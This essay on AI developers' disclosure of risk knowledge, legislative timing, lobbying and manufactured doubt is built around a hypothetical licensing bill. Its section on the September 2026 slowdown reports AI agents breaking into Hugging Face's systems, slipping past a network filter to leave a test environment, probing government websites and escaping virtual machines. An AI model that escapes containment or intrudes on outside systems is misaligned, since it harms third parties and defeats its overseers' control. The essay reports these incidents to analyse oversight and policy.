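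Citizens can't correct for these choices if they see only the final number. Pamuk proposes a kind of science court, in which experts who disagree argue their cases before a jury of citizens. As a simpler first step, the firm could publish its main assumptions and the range of its staff's views. It is still useful to divide labour between citizens and experts, but citizens need to see where the experts have made choices that belong to the public.

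### Explanation, intermediaries and dependence

To justify secrecy, a sceptic would have to show that citizens decide better without the firm's information. Their limited time, fears and party loyalties would affect the vote on the licensing bill either way, and keeping the estimate secret would only take away a fact that could correct some mistakes. The sceptic's best case is one where most people would draw the opposite conclusion from the one the material supports, as they did with the skin cream. Even then, presenting the material in a clearer table would do much less harm than keeping it secret.

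The objections therefore make a good case for better explanation, and for intermediaries such as journalists, universities and citizens' panels. They also count against treating the release of hundreds of pages of raw data as openness. But a summary alone isn't enough, because its author can choose what to leave out. The firm should also publish the supporting material, except for details that would help an attacker, so that other experts can challenge the summary.

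Most citizens would still depend on experts to tell them what the material means. *Beyond transparency* (2025) argues that attempts to open up the algorithms governments use can leave the public dependent on AI specialists, despite promising to empower people. It recommends that governments justify whole systems in terms the public can understand, by standards set through political processes. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, similarly asks for intelligible principles and ways to challenge decisions, but not an explanation of every output. The firm could follow this advice by explaining in a few pages why its model meets a risk limit set by the legislature.

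Disclosure still leaves people dependent on experts, but it lets them choose which experts to depend on. A patient who gets a second opinion still relies on doctors, but no longer on just one. The philosopher Alvin Goldman points out that people who can't follow an expert's reasoning can still ask whether other experts agree, whether the expert has a stake in the answer, and how good the expert's past judgements were. If the firm keeps its estimates secret, outsiders can see that it has a stake, but they can't find out whether other experts agree with its figures or compare its old estimates with what happened.

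AI could make second opinions easier to get. Enríquez and colleagues argue that language models can help citizens by summarising complicated debates and translating between languages, but warn that the models can be biased and tend to flatter users. A voter could ask a chatbot to explain all 300 pages in an evening. If the firm had built the chatbot, though, she would be relying on the firm's own product to judge the safety of its products, and would do well to ask a competitor's chatbot too.

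## When must the knowledge reach the public for control to be possible?

A legislature can get all the evidence it needs about a technology but get it too late to act. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people can change a technology easily only while they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes this as a tension between knowledge and control. A new technology's design is easy to alter, but its effects become clear only after people have deployed it widely and come to depend on it.

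### How a technology becomes hard to change

Collingridge called this growing dependence entrenchment, and his account of electricity supply shows how it can happen. Planners feared shortages more than waste, so they made generous forecasts of demand and built large power stations. Customers responded to the plentiful supply by using more electricity, which made the forecasts look right, so the planners built more large stations. Collingridge called this the "hedging circle". At each step, another large station seemed safer than saving energy or building smaller local plants, because the planners considered only the harm from having too little electricity.

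His remedy was to expect mistakes and to prefer decisions that people can correct. He defined "control cost" as the cost of correcting a mistaken decision. When nobody knows that cost in advance, he thought, it is better to choose options with low fixed costs, so that less money is lost if they fail. He also wanted society to keep several technologies available rather than rely on one. He distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the space shuttle. But a society that avoids large units to stay flexible also gives up their economies of scale.

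AI is a mixed case by these standards. A company can withdraw a model from its website in an afternoon, but it can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. Data centres have nearly all the features Collingridge distrusted, and a company that has built them to meet forecast demand also needs customers to use them.

### Ignorance that somebody could end

Collingridge's dilemma is about what anyone can know early on, but developers and the public often know different things. Sometimes nobody has the knowledge. For example, nobody knows how to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. In other cases, the knowledge exists but the public doesn't have it, as when American officials waited almost a year to publish how far dangerous fallout from the Castle Bravo test could spread. Disclosure can help only in the second kind of case, because developers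 can't disclose what they haven't found out.

A simple model shows when disclosure comes early enough. Suppose the public learns of a danger in month *K*, a legislature needs *L* months to act, and the technology becomes too expensive to change after month *E*. Control is practical only if

*K* + *L* ≤ *E*

The table assumes that *L* is 24 and *E* is 36.

| What the firm does | Public learns | Law takes effect | In time? |
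|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the danger in month 6 and hides it until an accident in month 30 | Month 30 | Month 54 | No |
| Finds the danger in month 6 and publishes at once | Month 6 | Month 30 | Yes |
| Finds the danger in month 20 and publishes at once | Month 20 | Month 44 | No |

Disclosure makes control possible in the second row. In the third, nobody knew soon enough for honesty to help. Earlier safety testing might have helped, and so might Collingridge's flexibility, which makes *E* larger. A legislature can also reduce *L* by passing a law in advance that takes effect when a developer's test results reach some threshold.

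The model also shows that a month's notice was enough in the licensing case only because a bill was already before the legislature. If legislators had to start from nothing, the firm would need to publish by month 12.

The two kinds of ignorance often occur together. Anthropic redacted material from METR's assessment of the company's research, so the public could not see it. But METR noted that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about what it showed overall. Publishing it would not have settled how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but it would have let more people work on the question.

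Having more people look at the evidence matters because a few experts can be wrong for a long time. Collingridge worried about the "Kehoe" problem, in which a few experts dominate a field. Genus and Stirling explain that it is named after the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Collingridge also blamed official secrecy for making experts' biases harder to discover.

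### Is early knowledge too uncertain to publish?

A developer could object that early evidence is too unreliable to publish. A worrying result may come from a fault in the test, and legislators who act on it could pass a bad law that is hard to change.

This is a good reason to spend a few weeks checking a result, but not to wait for certainty, because by then the technology may be entrenched. The firm relies on the same shaky evidence when it decides to keep training a model. It could answer that its decisions are easier to reverse than a statute. When that is true, legislators should respond with something easy to reverse, such as a temporary limit or a rule that expires after a year.

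Collingridge might have objected mainly to publishing the 2% estimate alone, because he thought it misleading to reduce ignorance and ambiguity to a single probability. The firm could meet this objection by also saying what its staff observed and how they might be wrong. Similarly, when METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, it gave a range of about 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The range is wide, but legislators could see from even its low end that progress had sped up.

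Developers can publish preliminary evidence when they want to. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early signs that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. But OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, when *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) mentioned the launch. The public therefore had less than four weeks' notice, and few legislatures could pass a technical law that quickly.

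### Does technology follow its own course?

Genus and Stirling found that writers on responsible innovation often cite Collingridge's dilemma but seldom engage with the rest of his work. They think the lasting value of his work lies in the qualities it recommends for developing technology, including openness, diversity and reversibility. People can look for these qualities now, without predicting the technology's effects. But Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge did not explain how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people could gain real influence over it. His preference for small steps is also poorly suited to problems such as climate change, which may require large changes quickly.

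Some critics object that the dilemma treats technology as if it develops on its own and society only chooses when to intervene. In practice, engineers, customers and officials shape a technology throughout its development. Collingridge replied in 1985 that the story of technology "obviously involves its social and institutional aspects as well". Genus and Stirling accept that he was aware of institutions, but think his talk of "control" still sounds deterministic.

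The critics are right that month 36 in the table depends partly on the firm, which helps to decide when its models become hard to withdraw, for example by signing long contracts with hospitals or letting people download a model. If legislators know about a danger, they can ask the firm to delay these steps while they debate. But the firm could also take the steps sooner to get ahead of a new law. Legislators therefore need to know the firm's deployment plans as well as its risk estimates.

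### A hundredfold in two years

AI may give legislators much less time than power stations did. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model can complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace held while a bill took two years to become law, the horizon would grow by a factor of

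2^(24 / 3.6) ≈ 102

Public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours. A hundredfold increase would bring that to about 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

Small errors in the doubling time have a large effect on this figure. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a 10% error would change the two-year growth to about 67-fold or 170-fold. The horizons themselves were less reliable and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That error matters less to a legislature than its size suggests, because at the current pace horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in only about four months.

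The more serious doubts are about what the horizon measures. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that a jump from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. So the same multiple can represent very different amounts of progress.

Progress is also fastest where a computer can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The research group Epoch AI cautions that the recent acceleration may not extend to work that is hard to verify.

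A hundredfold longer horizon would not mean a hundredfold greater risk, and the trend could slow down or speed up within two years. But even if the doubling time stretched to six months, the horizon would grow 16-fold before the law took effect. The firm's 2% estimate could be badly out of date by then. A developer would need to publish revised estimates with each major model, ideally before using the model internally.

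### The slowdown of September 2026

In September 2026 the companies themselves offered to slow down. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. On 9 September, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported a warning from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that labs might need to slow down as AI did more of their research and monitoring became less reliable.

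Three days later Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack might have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He wanted companies to take enough time to make models safe and let outside evaluators confirm it, but not to halt training. He thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and that slowing down would also give the public more time to deliberate.

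OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed the same day and said he would match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay but did not make similar commitments (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

On 20 September one of OpenAI's agents used a gap in a network filter to reach a public chatbot outside its test environment. The company's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). On 25 September OpenAI paused training of its latest models, though ChatGPT stayed available. It announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal government websites over the summer, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government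 sites* (2026). OpenAI had already halted development once that summer, after the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI's managers, not a legislature, decided when to stop, which safeguards would be enough and when to start again. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Four subscribers to AI services objected on other grounds and sued the companies, alleging that they broke antitrust law by coordinating the slowdown. Even if a company is wise to pause, its managers are still deciding a public question.

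The pause gained legislatures very little time. OpenAI resumed training four weeks later, after tightening security and barring internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Even if every developer had stopped for those four weeks, time horizons would still have grown about 85-fold over a two-year legislative process, instead of about 100-fold. A lasting slowdown would do much more. If the doubling time rose from 3.6 to 7.2 months, time horizons would grow only tenfold in two years. It is too early to tell whether the pledges will lead to such a slowdown.

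The companies' disclosures informed legislators but gave them little extra time to act. In September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all disclosed incidents in which their models had probed or broken into outside systems. When OpenAI resumed training, its *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how its strongest models had attacked the new defences, including by escaping from virtual machines and finding new routes to the internet.

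But some of the most relevant knowledge reached the public late or through journalists. OpenAI disclosed the summer's incidents on government websites only in late September. Lau and colleagues recount that on 29 September *The New York Times* reported that the company's executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. The company knew about those warnings but had not shared them with the public.

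Congress did not pass a law in response to the new information. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, while President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and signed a voluntary accord with the companies. If the senators had seen the important evidence and still preferred not to regulate, nobody could object on grounds of self-government. But they probably had not seen enough of it, because the companies still chose most of what to reveal.

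The companies have since moved towards asking for legislation. On 21 October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* promised concrete proposals for pacing "soon". In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) said that outside evaluators had begun working inside Anthropic. Amodei still considered a full pause infeasible and undesirable, but he outlined a law that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. To set such a limit, legislators would need to know how quickly AI is already accelerating research inside the companies, but Anthropic has redacted most of METR's best evidence of this.

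## How does lobbying with private risk knowledge distort public decisions?

A legislator who wants to set speed limits for AI, or even to vote sensibly on the licensing bill, will probably have to ask the developers for help. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, and the staff who read them also handle housing, farming and veterans. Companies are happy to help, and doing so gives them a chance to practise informational lobbying, which means influencing lawmakers by choosing which facts to give them. This requires neither bribes nor lies. The firm's lobbyists could hand out an accurate study of what licensing would cost without mentioning the 2% estimate.

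### Why lawmakers welcome lobbyists

The evidence that lobbying buys votes is mixed. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) discusses a careful study of American farm bills, which estimated that farm groups bought votes on the 1985 bill with only about $180 in extra contributions. Hall and Deardorff remark that legislators were practically giving their votes away at that price.

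Lobbyists mainly visit legislators who already agree with them, so they don't spend most of their time persuading people. Hall and Deardorff explain this by arguing that lobbying is usually a subsidy. Legislators care about many issues and have too little time for most of them, so a lobbyist gives allies free research, political intelligence and labour to help them pursue goals they already have.

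Their model implies that this help can also change what a legislator works on. Suppose her office has 100 hours a month and spends 20 on AI and 80 on housing. The firm offers an hour of its own experts' time for every hour she spends on AI, so she can make the same progress on AI in half the time. If she is fairly willing to trade progress on one issue for progress on the other (an elasticity of substitution of 2 in the model), she will now spend about 33 hours on AI and 67 on housing. AI gets 67 hours of work in total, more than three times as much as before, while housing loses 13 hours without the legislator doing anything unethical or tenants knowing about it.

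Hall and Deardorff mostly assume that lobbyists and their allies want the same thing, so lobbyists have little reason to mislead them. They accept that dissembling could become a problem where aims differ. In the licensing case, a legislator might oppose the bill because she thinks it is too expensive for the safety it would add. She is the firm's ally, but she would want to know about the 2% estimate, and the firm would rather she didn't. She may then tell her colleagues in good faith that the risk is tiny. By staying silent, the firm could therefore mislead its allies in the legislature more than anyone else.

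### How much can words convey?

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed party advising someone whose interests differ from its own. Economists call this cheap talk, because the adviser can say anything without penalty and nobody can check it. In the model, the adviser can't credibly report exactly what it knows. It can only indicate a range, which narrows as the two sides' interests get closer.

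Suppose a model's risk is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. The legislature wants rules exactly as strict as the risk, and the firm always wants them ten points laxer. If the legislature believed whatever number the firm reported, a firm whose model had a risk of 50 would report 40. So the legislature can't take exact numbers at face value.

The firm can still credibly say "low" or "high" if everyone understands "low" to mean any risk up to 70. The legislature then sets strictness at the middle of the range, 35 for "low" and 85 for "high". A firm with a risk of exactly 70 wants a strictness of 60, which is 25 points from either response, so it doesn't care which word it uses. Below 70 it prefers to say "low", and above 70 it prefers "high", because even the firm would find 35 too lax. If the firm wanted rules only one point laxer than the legislature did, it could credibly distinguish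 up to seven ranges. If it wanted them 25 or more points laxer, it would say "low" whatever the risk, and the legislature would learn nothing.

A company's assurance that its model is low-risk can give legislators some information, but they should allow for the company's interests and assume that it would also call some fairly alarming risks "low". If the company would oppose licensing at any level of risk, legislators can't learn anything about the risk from its assurance.

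### When silence should give the firm away

Test results that outsiders can check differ from assurances. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which people can withhold information but not lie, an approach that dates to 1981 work by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. These models lead to an optimistic conclusion about secrecy.

Suppose the firm's estimate is equally likely to be 1%, 2%, 3% or 4%, everyone knows the firm has an estimate, and the firm can prove what it is. If the firm always stayed silent, legislators would assume the average, 2.5%. A firm with an estimate of 1% or 2% would do better to publish. Legislators would then infer that a silent firm had 3% or 4%, or 3.5% on average, so a firm with 3% would publish too. Only a firm with 4% would stay silent, and legislators would know its estimate from its silence. Economists call this "unravelling".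 If unravelling always happened, the firm in the licensing case would gain nothing by hiding its estimate.

How much legislators can infer from a firm's silence depends on whether they know the firm has evidence. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers withhold even information that wouldn't help a competitor. One explanation is that outsiders can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding something or has nothing to report.

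An example shows how much this helps a firm hide bad news. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model is high-risk. The firm has conclusive evidence half the time, whether or not the model is high-risk, and publishes it only if it shows that the model is not. In 100 such cases, we would expect the following.

| | Firm has evidence | Firm has no evidence |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 15 cases, silent | 15 cases, silent |
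| Low risk | 35 cases, publishes | 35 cases, silent |

The firm is silent in 65 cases, and the model is high-risk in 30 of them. After silence, a careful legislator should therefore put the chance of high risk at

0.30 / 0.65 ≈ 46%

If she knew that the firm had evidence, she would put the probability of high risk at 100%, because a firm with good news would have published it. Suppose she would vote for licensing only if she thought the model was more likely than not to be high-risk. At 46% she votes against it, so the firm gets the vote it wanted without saying anything false, even in the 15 of the 65 silent cases where it knows that the risk is high.

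The result depends heavily on how often firms have evidence. If they had it 90% of the time, silence would raise her estimate to 81%, compared with just 32% if they had it only 10% of the time. A firm that wants its silence to look innocent therefore has a reason to make testing seem rare or difficult.

### Say what you tested

If the law required the firm to say whether it had tested the model, but not to publish the results, the 65 silent cases would split into two groups. In 15, the firm would admit to having results it wouldn't show, and the legislator would know the risk was high. In the other 50, it would truthfully say it had no results, and she would go back to her original estimate of 30%.

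A law that required firms to publish their test results but not to list their tests would be easy to evade. A firm could run 20 tests, publish the 12 reassuring results and claim or imply that there were no others, and outsiders would not know to look for the rest. A duty to say what has been tested therefore matters as much as a duty to publish what the tests found. Developers run many tests on many versions of a model, so the list should include tests of models they use only internally.

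A list of tests isn't enough, because readers must still draw the right conclusion from a missing result. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple game in which some players had private information and others had to respond to what the informed players disclosed. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the others weren't sceptical enough about what was withheld, at least without repeated feedback. Legislators rarely get such feedback, since they may vote on an AI licensing bill only once in their careers.

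A duty to list tests also gives a firm a reason not to run them. Legislators could respond by requiring certain tests or by treating an untested model as dangerous.

### Is selective disclosure corruption?

No money changes hands in the licensing case, and the legislators don't know that anything is missing, but some accounts of corruption don't require a bribe. In *Ethics in Congress* (1995), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described institutional corruption, in which a legislator's gain is political rather than personal. For example, she might accept a campaign contribution and then bypass proper procedure to help the donor. This counts as corruption if such exchanges tend to damage the legislature or the democratic process.

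Selective disclosure tends to damage the process, but it fits the rest of Thompson's account poorly. A legislator who reads the firm's cost study and votes against the bill has done the firm no improper favour, and any wrongdoing is the firm's.

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argues more broadly that an institution can become corrupt when it depends on the wrong people, even if everyone follows the rules. Marginal Revolution's *A model of political corruption* (2011) quotes a summary by the journalist Matt Yglesias that applies this idea to lobbying as a subsidy. In this account, new legislators arrive with several causes, find that they need lobbyists' expertise and connections, and drift towards the causes that wealthy interests also support, so "no one is bribed, but the political process is corrupted."

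Hall and Deardorff reach a similar conclusion about equality. Lobbyists help legislators do more for their constituents, which is good for representation. But if the help is tied to particular issues, it favours groups that can afford to provide it. They write that this compromises representation even though no individual representative is compromised.

Lessig's account fits selective disclosure better than Thompson's does, although legislators' dependence on a company for facts is a problem only when the company gains from their ignorance and they have no other easy source. Their dependence on the weather service is harmless because the service has no stake in whether they expect rain. If legislators could easily get the facts elsewhere, a company's silence would be ordinary advocacy.

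### Can rivals supply the missing facts?

Defenders of lobbying think legislators can usually get the facts elsewhere. The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, and that right would be worth little if petitioners had to make their opponents' case. A charity that campaigns for the licensing bill probably won't dwell on the bill's cost. On this view, each side presents its best evidence, and legislators learn the truth from the contest. Hall and Deardorff point out that legislators also hear from colleagues, committee staff and the White House, and that many think tanks get a hearing despite having no money to give to campaigns.

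This is a good defence when both sides can obtain the evidence. If the firm exaggerates the cost of licensing, an economist can check its figures. If it overstates the safety of a model that the public can use, researchers can test the model. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) shows that selective disclosure can even benefit the people who receive it, depending partly on how wary they are and how much competition there is.

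But rivals can't supply a fact that only the firm has. The charity can't test a model that the firm uses internally. More money would let the charity advertise more, but it wouldn't reveal the 2% estimate, which none of the legislators' other sources has seen either. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that people can challenge AI companies' decisions only if they have access to alternative and independent information.

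Competing developers might know more, but they often have the same reason to keep quiet. If a licence would apply to all of them, a company that revealed a competitor's bad results would invite questions about its own. According to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Their industry body said in February 2026 that members had done so, but did not say which members or what kinds of incident were involved. There may be good security reasons to keep this information private, but it means that several companies can know about a danger without any of them telling a legislator.

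Competitors are more useful as sources of information when they disagree about regulation. A developer that already meets the proposed standard may gain from a law that binds everyone, which would give it a reason to explain what the others don't do. AI companies have taken quite different positions on regulation.

### What AI companies have lobbied for

The Future of Life Institute's index compares companies' positions on several bills, using evidence up to June 2026. The bills include California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, and the state's later transparency law, SB 53. Illinois passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, in 2026. The last column covers attempts to override state AI laws with federal law.

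| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 | Federal override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Raised concerns, then gave cautious support | Endorsed | Endorsed | Opposed in 2025, though it prefers federal rules for frontier safety |
| OpenAI | Opposed | No public position | Endorsed | Supported in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Opposed | A trade group representing Google opposed it | A trade group including Google opposed it | Warned that state rules could hinder innovation |
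| Meta | Lobbied against it | No public position | A trade group including Meta opposed it | Supported in 2025 |

OpenAI's position has changed the most. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company first opposed a California law that it later tried to toughen. On 9 September 2026 it asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment and incident reporting, along with safety checks that a model would have to pass before deployment. It also backed four more California bills. Six days later OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, the first time it had backed a federal requirement for outside audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

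Stanciuc comments that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. That is probably true, and large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones. But we wouldn't expect an industry that simply wanted to keep legislators uninformed to ask for audits and incident reports, which would give legislators some of the knowledge they lack.

Spending on lobbying is growing quickly. The Project On Government Oversight found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in those months. These totals don't show what the companies lobbied for. Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53 when OpenAI took no public position, spent $3.53 million in the first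 half of the year, compared with OpenAI's $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

Much more money went into elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million that AI developers, executives and investors gave to political groups before the midterms. Most of it went through groups that don't name their donors and super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums if they stay independent of candidates. The money went to both sides of the debate over AI regulation. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz set up Leading the Future, which opposes what it calls burdensome regulation, including mandatory safety testing before release. OpenAI says it doesn't directly fund any super PAC. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards.

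Sledge (2026) tracked the spending in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. According to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI bill in New York and who lost. But spending didn't reliably win races. White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency groups had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the November election.

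The Campaign Legal Center worries that spending on this scale drowns out ordinary voters. That concern is serious, but withholding risk knowledge is a different problem, because voters can see an expensive campaign and react against it, as some may have done in November, but can't react to a risk estimate they have never heard of.

### Words, lobbying and withheld knowledge

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that the reassuring public messages of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. OpenAI's Sam Altman, for instance, urged the Senate in 2023 to require federal licences and outside audits. In 2025 he told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. A year later OpenAI was asking for mandatory checks before deployment.

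The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, so its judgement isn't neutral, although it relied on an outside panel and published its evidence. A person can also believe AI is dangerous and still think a particular bill is badly written. The changes in Altman's position are a problem mainly because legislators can't tell what caused them. He may have learned something new about the risks, or the company's interests may have changed. To find out, legislators would need OpenAI's test results from each of those years.

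None of this shows that a company hid a known danger to defeat a bill. American lobbying reports list the issues and the money, but not what lobbyists told legislators or left out. The evidence that companies have withheld or delayed information is better. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence and published a less precise version of its August report, and OpenAI was late to disclose its agents' behaviour on government websites. But Anthropic was open about the redactions, and it had supported several of the bills that would make companies disclose more. Any connection between OpenAI's documented delay and its lobbying is a guess.

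OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body about serious incidents. Its policy therefore allowed it to keep such incidents private, but this does not show that it did so to influence a vote.

The worked example suggests that when a company that opposes a bill publishes no test results, legislators should become more suspicious, but not certain, that it is hiding something. They can learn more by asking the company at a public hearing which tests it has run on its most capable internal model and which results it hasn't published. A refusal to answer would be more informative than ordinary silence, and a deliberate lie to Congress can be a crime.

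## Is manufacturing doubt a wrong against democratic deliberation?

The firm in the licensing case only keeps quiet about its estimate. Some companies have gone further and manufactured doubt about established scientific findings. The best-documented example is the American tobacco industry, because lawsuits forced cigarette makers to hand over their internal documents.

### How cigarette makers did it

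In December 1952 *Reader's Digest* published "Cancer by the Carton", and the next year doctors reported that mice painted with cigarette tar developed cancers. The presidents of the main American cigarette companies met at the end of 1953 to plan a response and jointly hired a public relations firm. The method they used over the following decades had roughly five parts.

1. They stopped competing on safety. Each company agreed not to suggest that its cigarettes were less risky than its rivals', which would have implied that there was a risk.
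2. They declared the question open. In January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in newspapers across the country. They said that nobody had proved smoking caused lung cancer and that more research was needed, and they kept to this position for more than 40 years.
3. They circulated other people's research. In 1954 their new research committee sent a pamphlet emphasising favourable studies to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers.
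4. They paid for research of their own. Company lawyers directed some of it and aimed for favourable results, which the companies then cited as the work of disinterested scientists.
5. They hid their involvement. A law firm that represented the industry ran a "learned society" on indoor air quality and handled its bills, so that nobody could trace the money to the cigarette makers.

The companies also spent over $600 million on the Tobacco Institute, which spoke for them in public, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's brief summarising the trial findings in *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*. The institute ran a "College of Tobacco Knowledge" that taught hundreds of people how to talk about cancer, statistics and smokers' rights, according to *INDRA* (2026), which draws on the industry's archives.

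Some people in the tobacco industry were frank about their purpose. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* quotes a 1969 document from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson: "Doubt is our product". The Tobacco Institute's head of public relations warned its president that a court might find they were making false statements to sell cigarettes.

After a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler held in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2006) that tobacco companies had defrauded smokers for decades. Among other things, they had suppressed research and falsely denied that smoking caused disease, that nicotine was addictive and that they marketed to young people. She did not accept all of the government's allegations, finding, for example, that it had failed to prove the companies deliberately avoided making less hazardous cigarettes. An appeals court largely upheld her decision in 2009.

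### What ExxonMobil projected and what it said

The oil company Exxon, which became ExxonMobil in 1999, employed its own climate scientists from the late 1970s. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) collected every warming projection they could find in the company's internal documents and its scientists' papers from 1977 to 2003. They compared the resulting 16 projections, from 12 documents, with the temperatures that followed.

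On average, the company's scientists projected warming of 0.20°C per decade, compared with 0.19°C in independent academic and government models. Between 63% and 83% of the company's projections were consistent with later observations, depending on how one counts and measures them. Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100% means perfect agreement with observations and a score below zero means the projection was less accurate than assuming no warming. The company's projections averaged 67% and the independent ones 69%.

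The company's public statements were very different.

| What its scientists reported | What the company said publicly |
|---|---|
| Warming of about 0.2°C per decade, with an uncertainty of 21% either way | In 2000, its chief executive wrote that science could not yet support "reasonable predictions" |
| Human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years | In 2004, it said uncertainties still limited its ability to determine the human role in recent climate change |
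| 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would bring 1.3°C more warming than 450 (1982) | In 2015, its next chief executive said nobody really knew how the effects would differ, because the models "simply are not that good" |
| Carbon dioxide would make the Earth hotter than at any time in 150,000 years (1977) | In 2001, it pointed out that people had worried about global cooling in the 1970s |

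The company could not have known in 1982 how accurate its projections would prove, but its scientists' margins of error already ruled out zero human-caused warming. Two of the three researchers have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, so they are not neutral, but anyone can check their figures against the documents.

ExxonMobil concealed less than the cigarette makers did. Five of the 12 documents were peer-reviewed papers, which legislators could have read while the chief executive was calling the science too uncertain. Disclosure alone would not have solved the problem, because the company could use its much larger public platform to make its own scientists' findings look doubtful.

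### Misleading people with true results

The cigarette makers told many lies, but they may not have needed to lie to create doubt. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) used computer simulations in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* to study a propagandist who shares only real findings by honest scientists.

Their model has two possible actions. Everyone knows that action A works half the time. Action B works slightly more often, but scientists don't know whether it is slightly better or worse than A. Scientists who favour B test it and share their results, and everyone updates their beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. Policymakers start out sceptical of B and run no tests. They hear from some of the scientists and from the propagandist, who passes on every result that makes B look worse than A.

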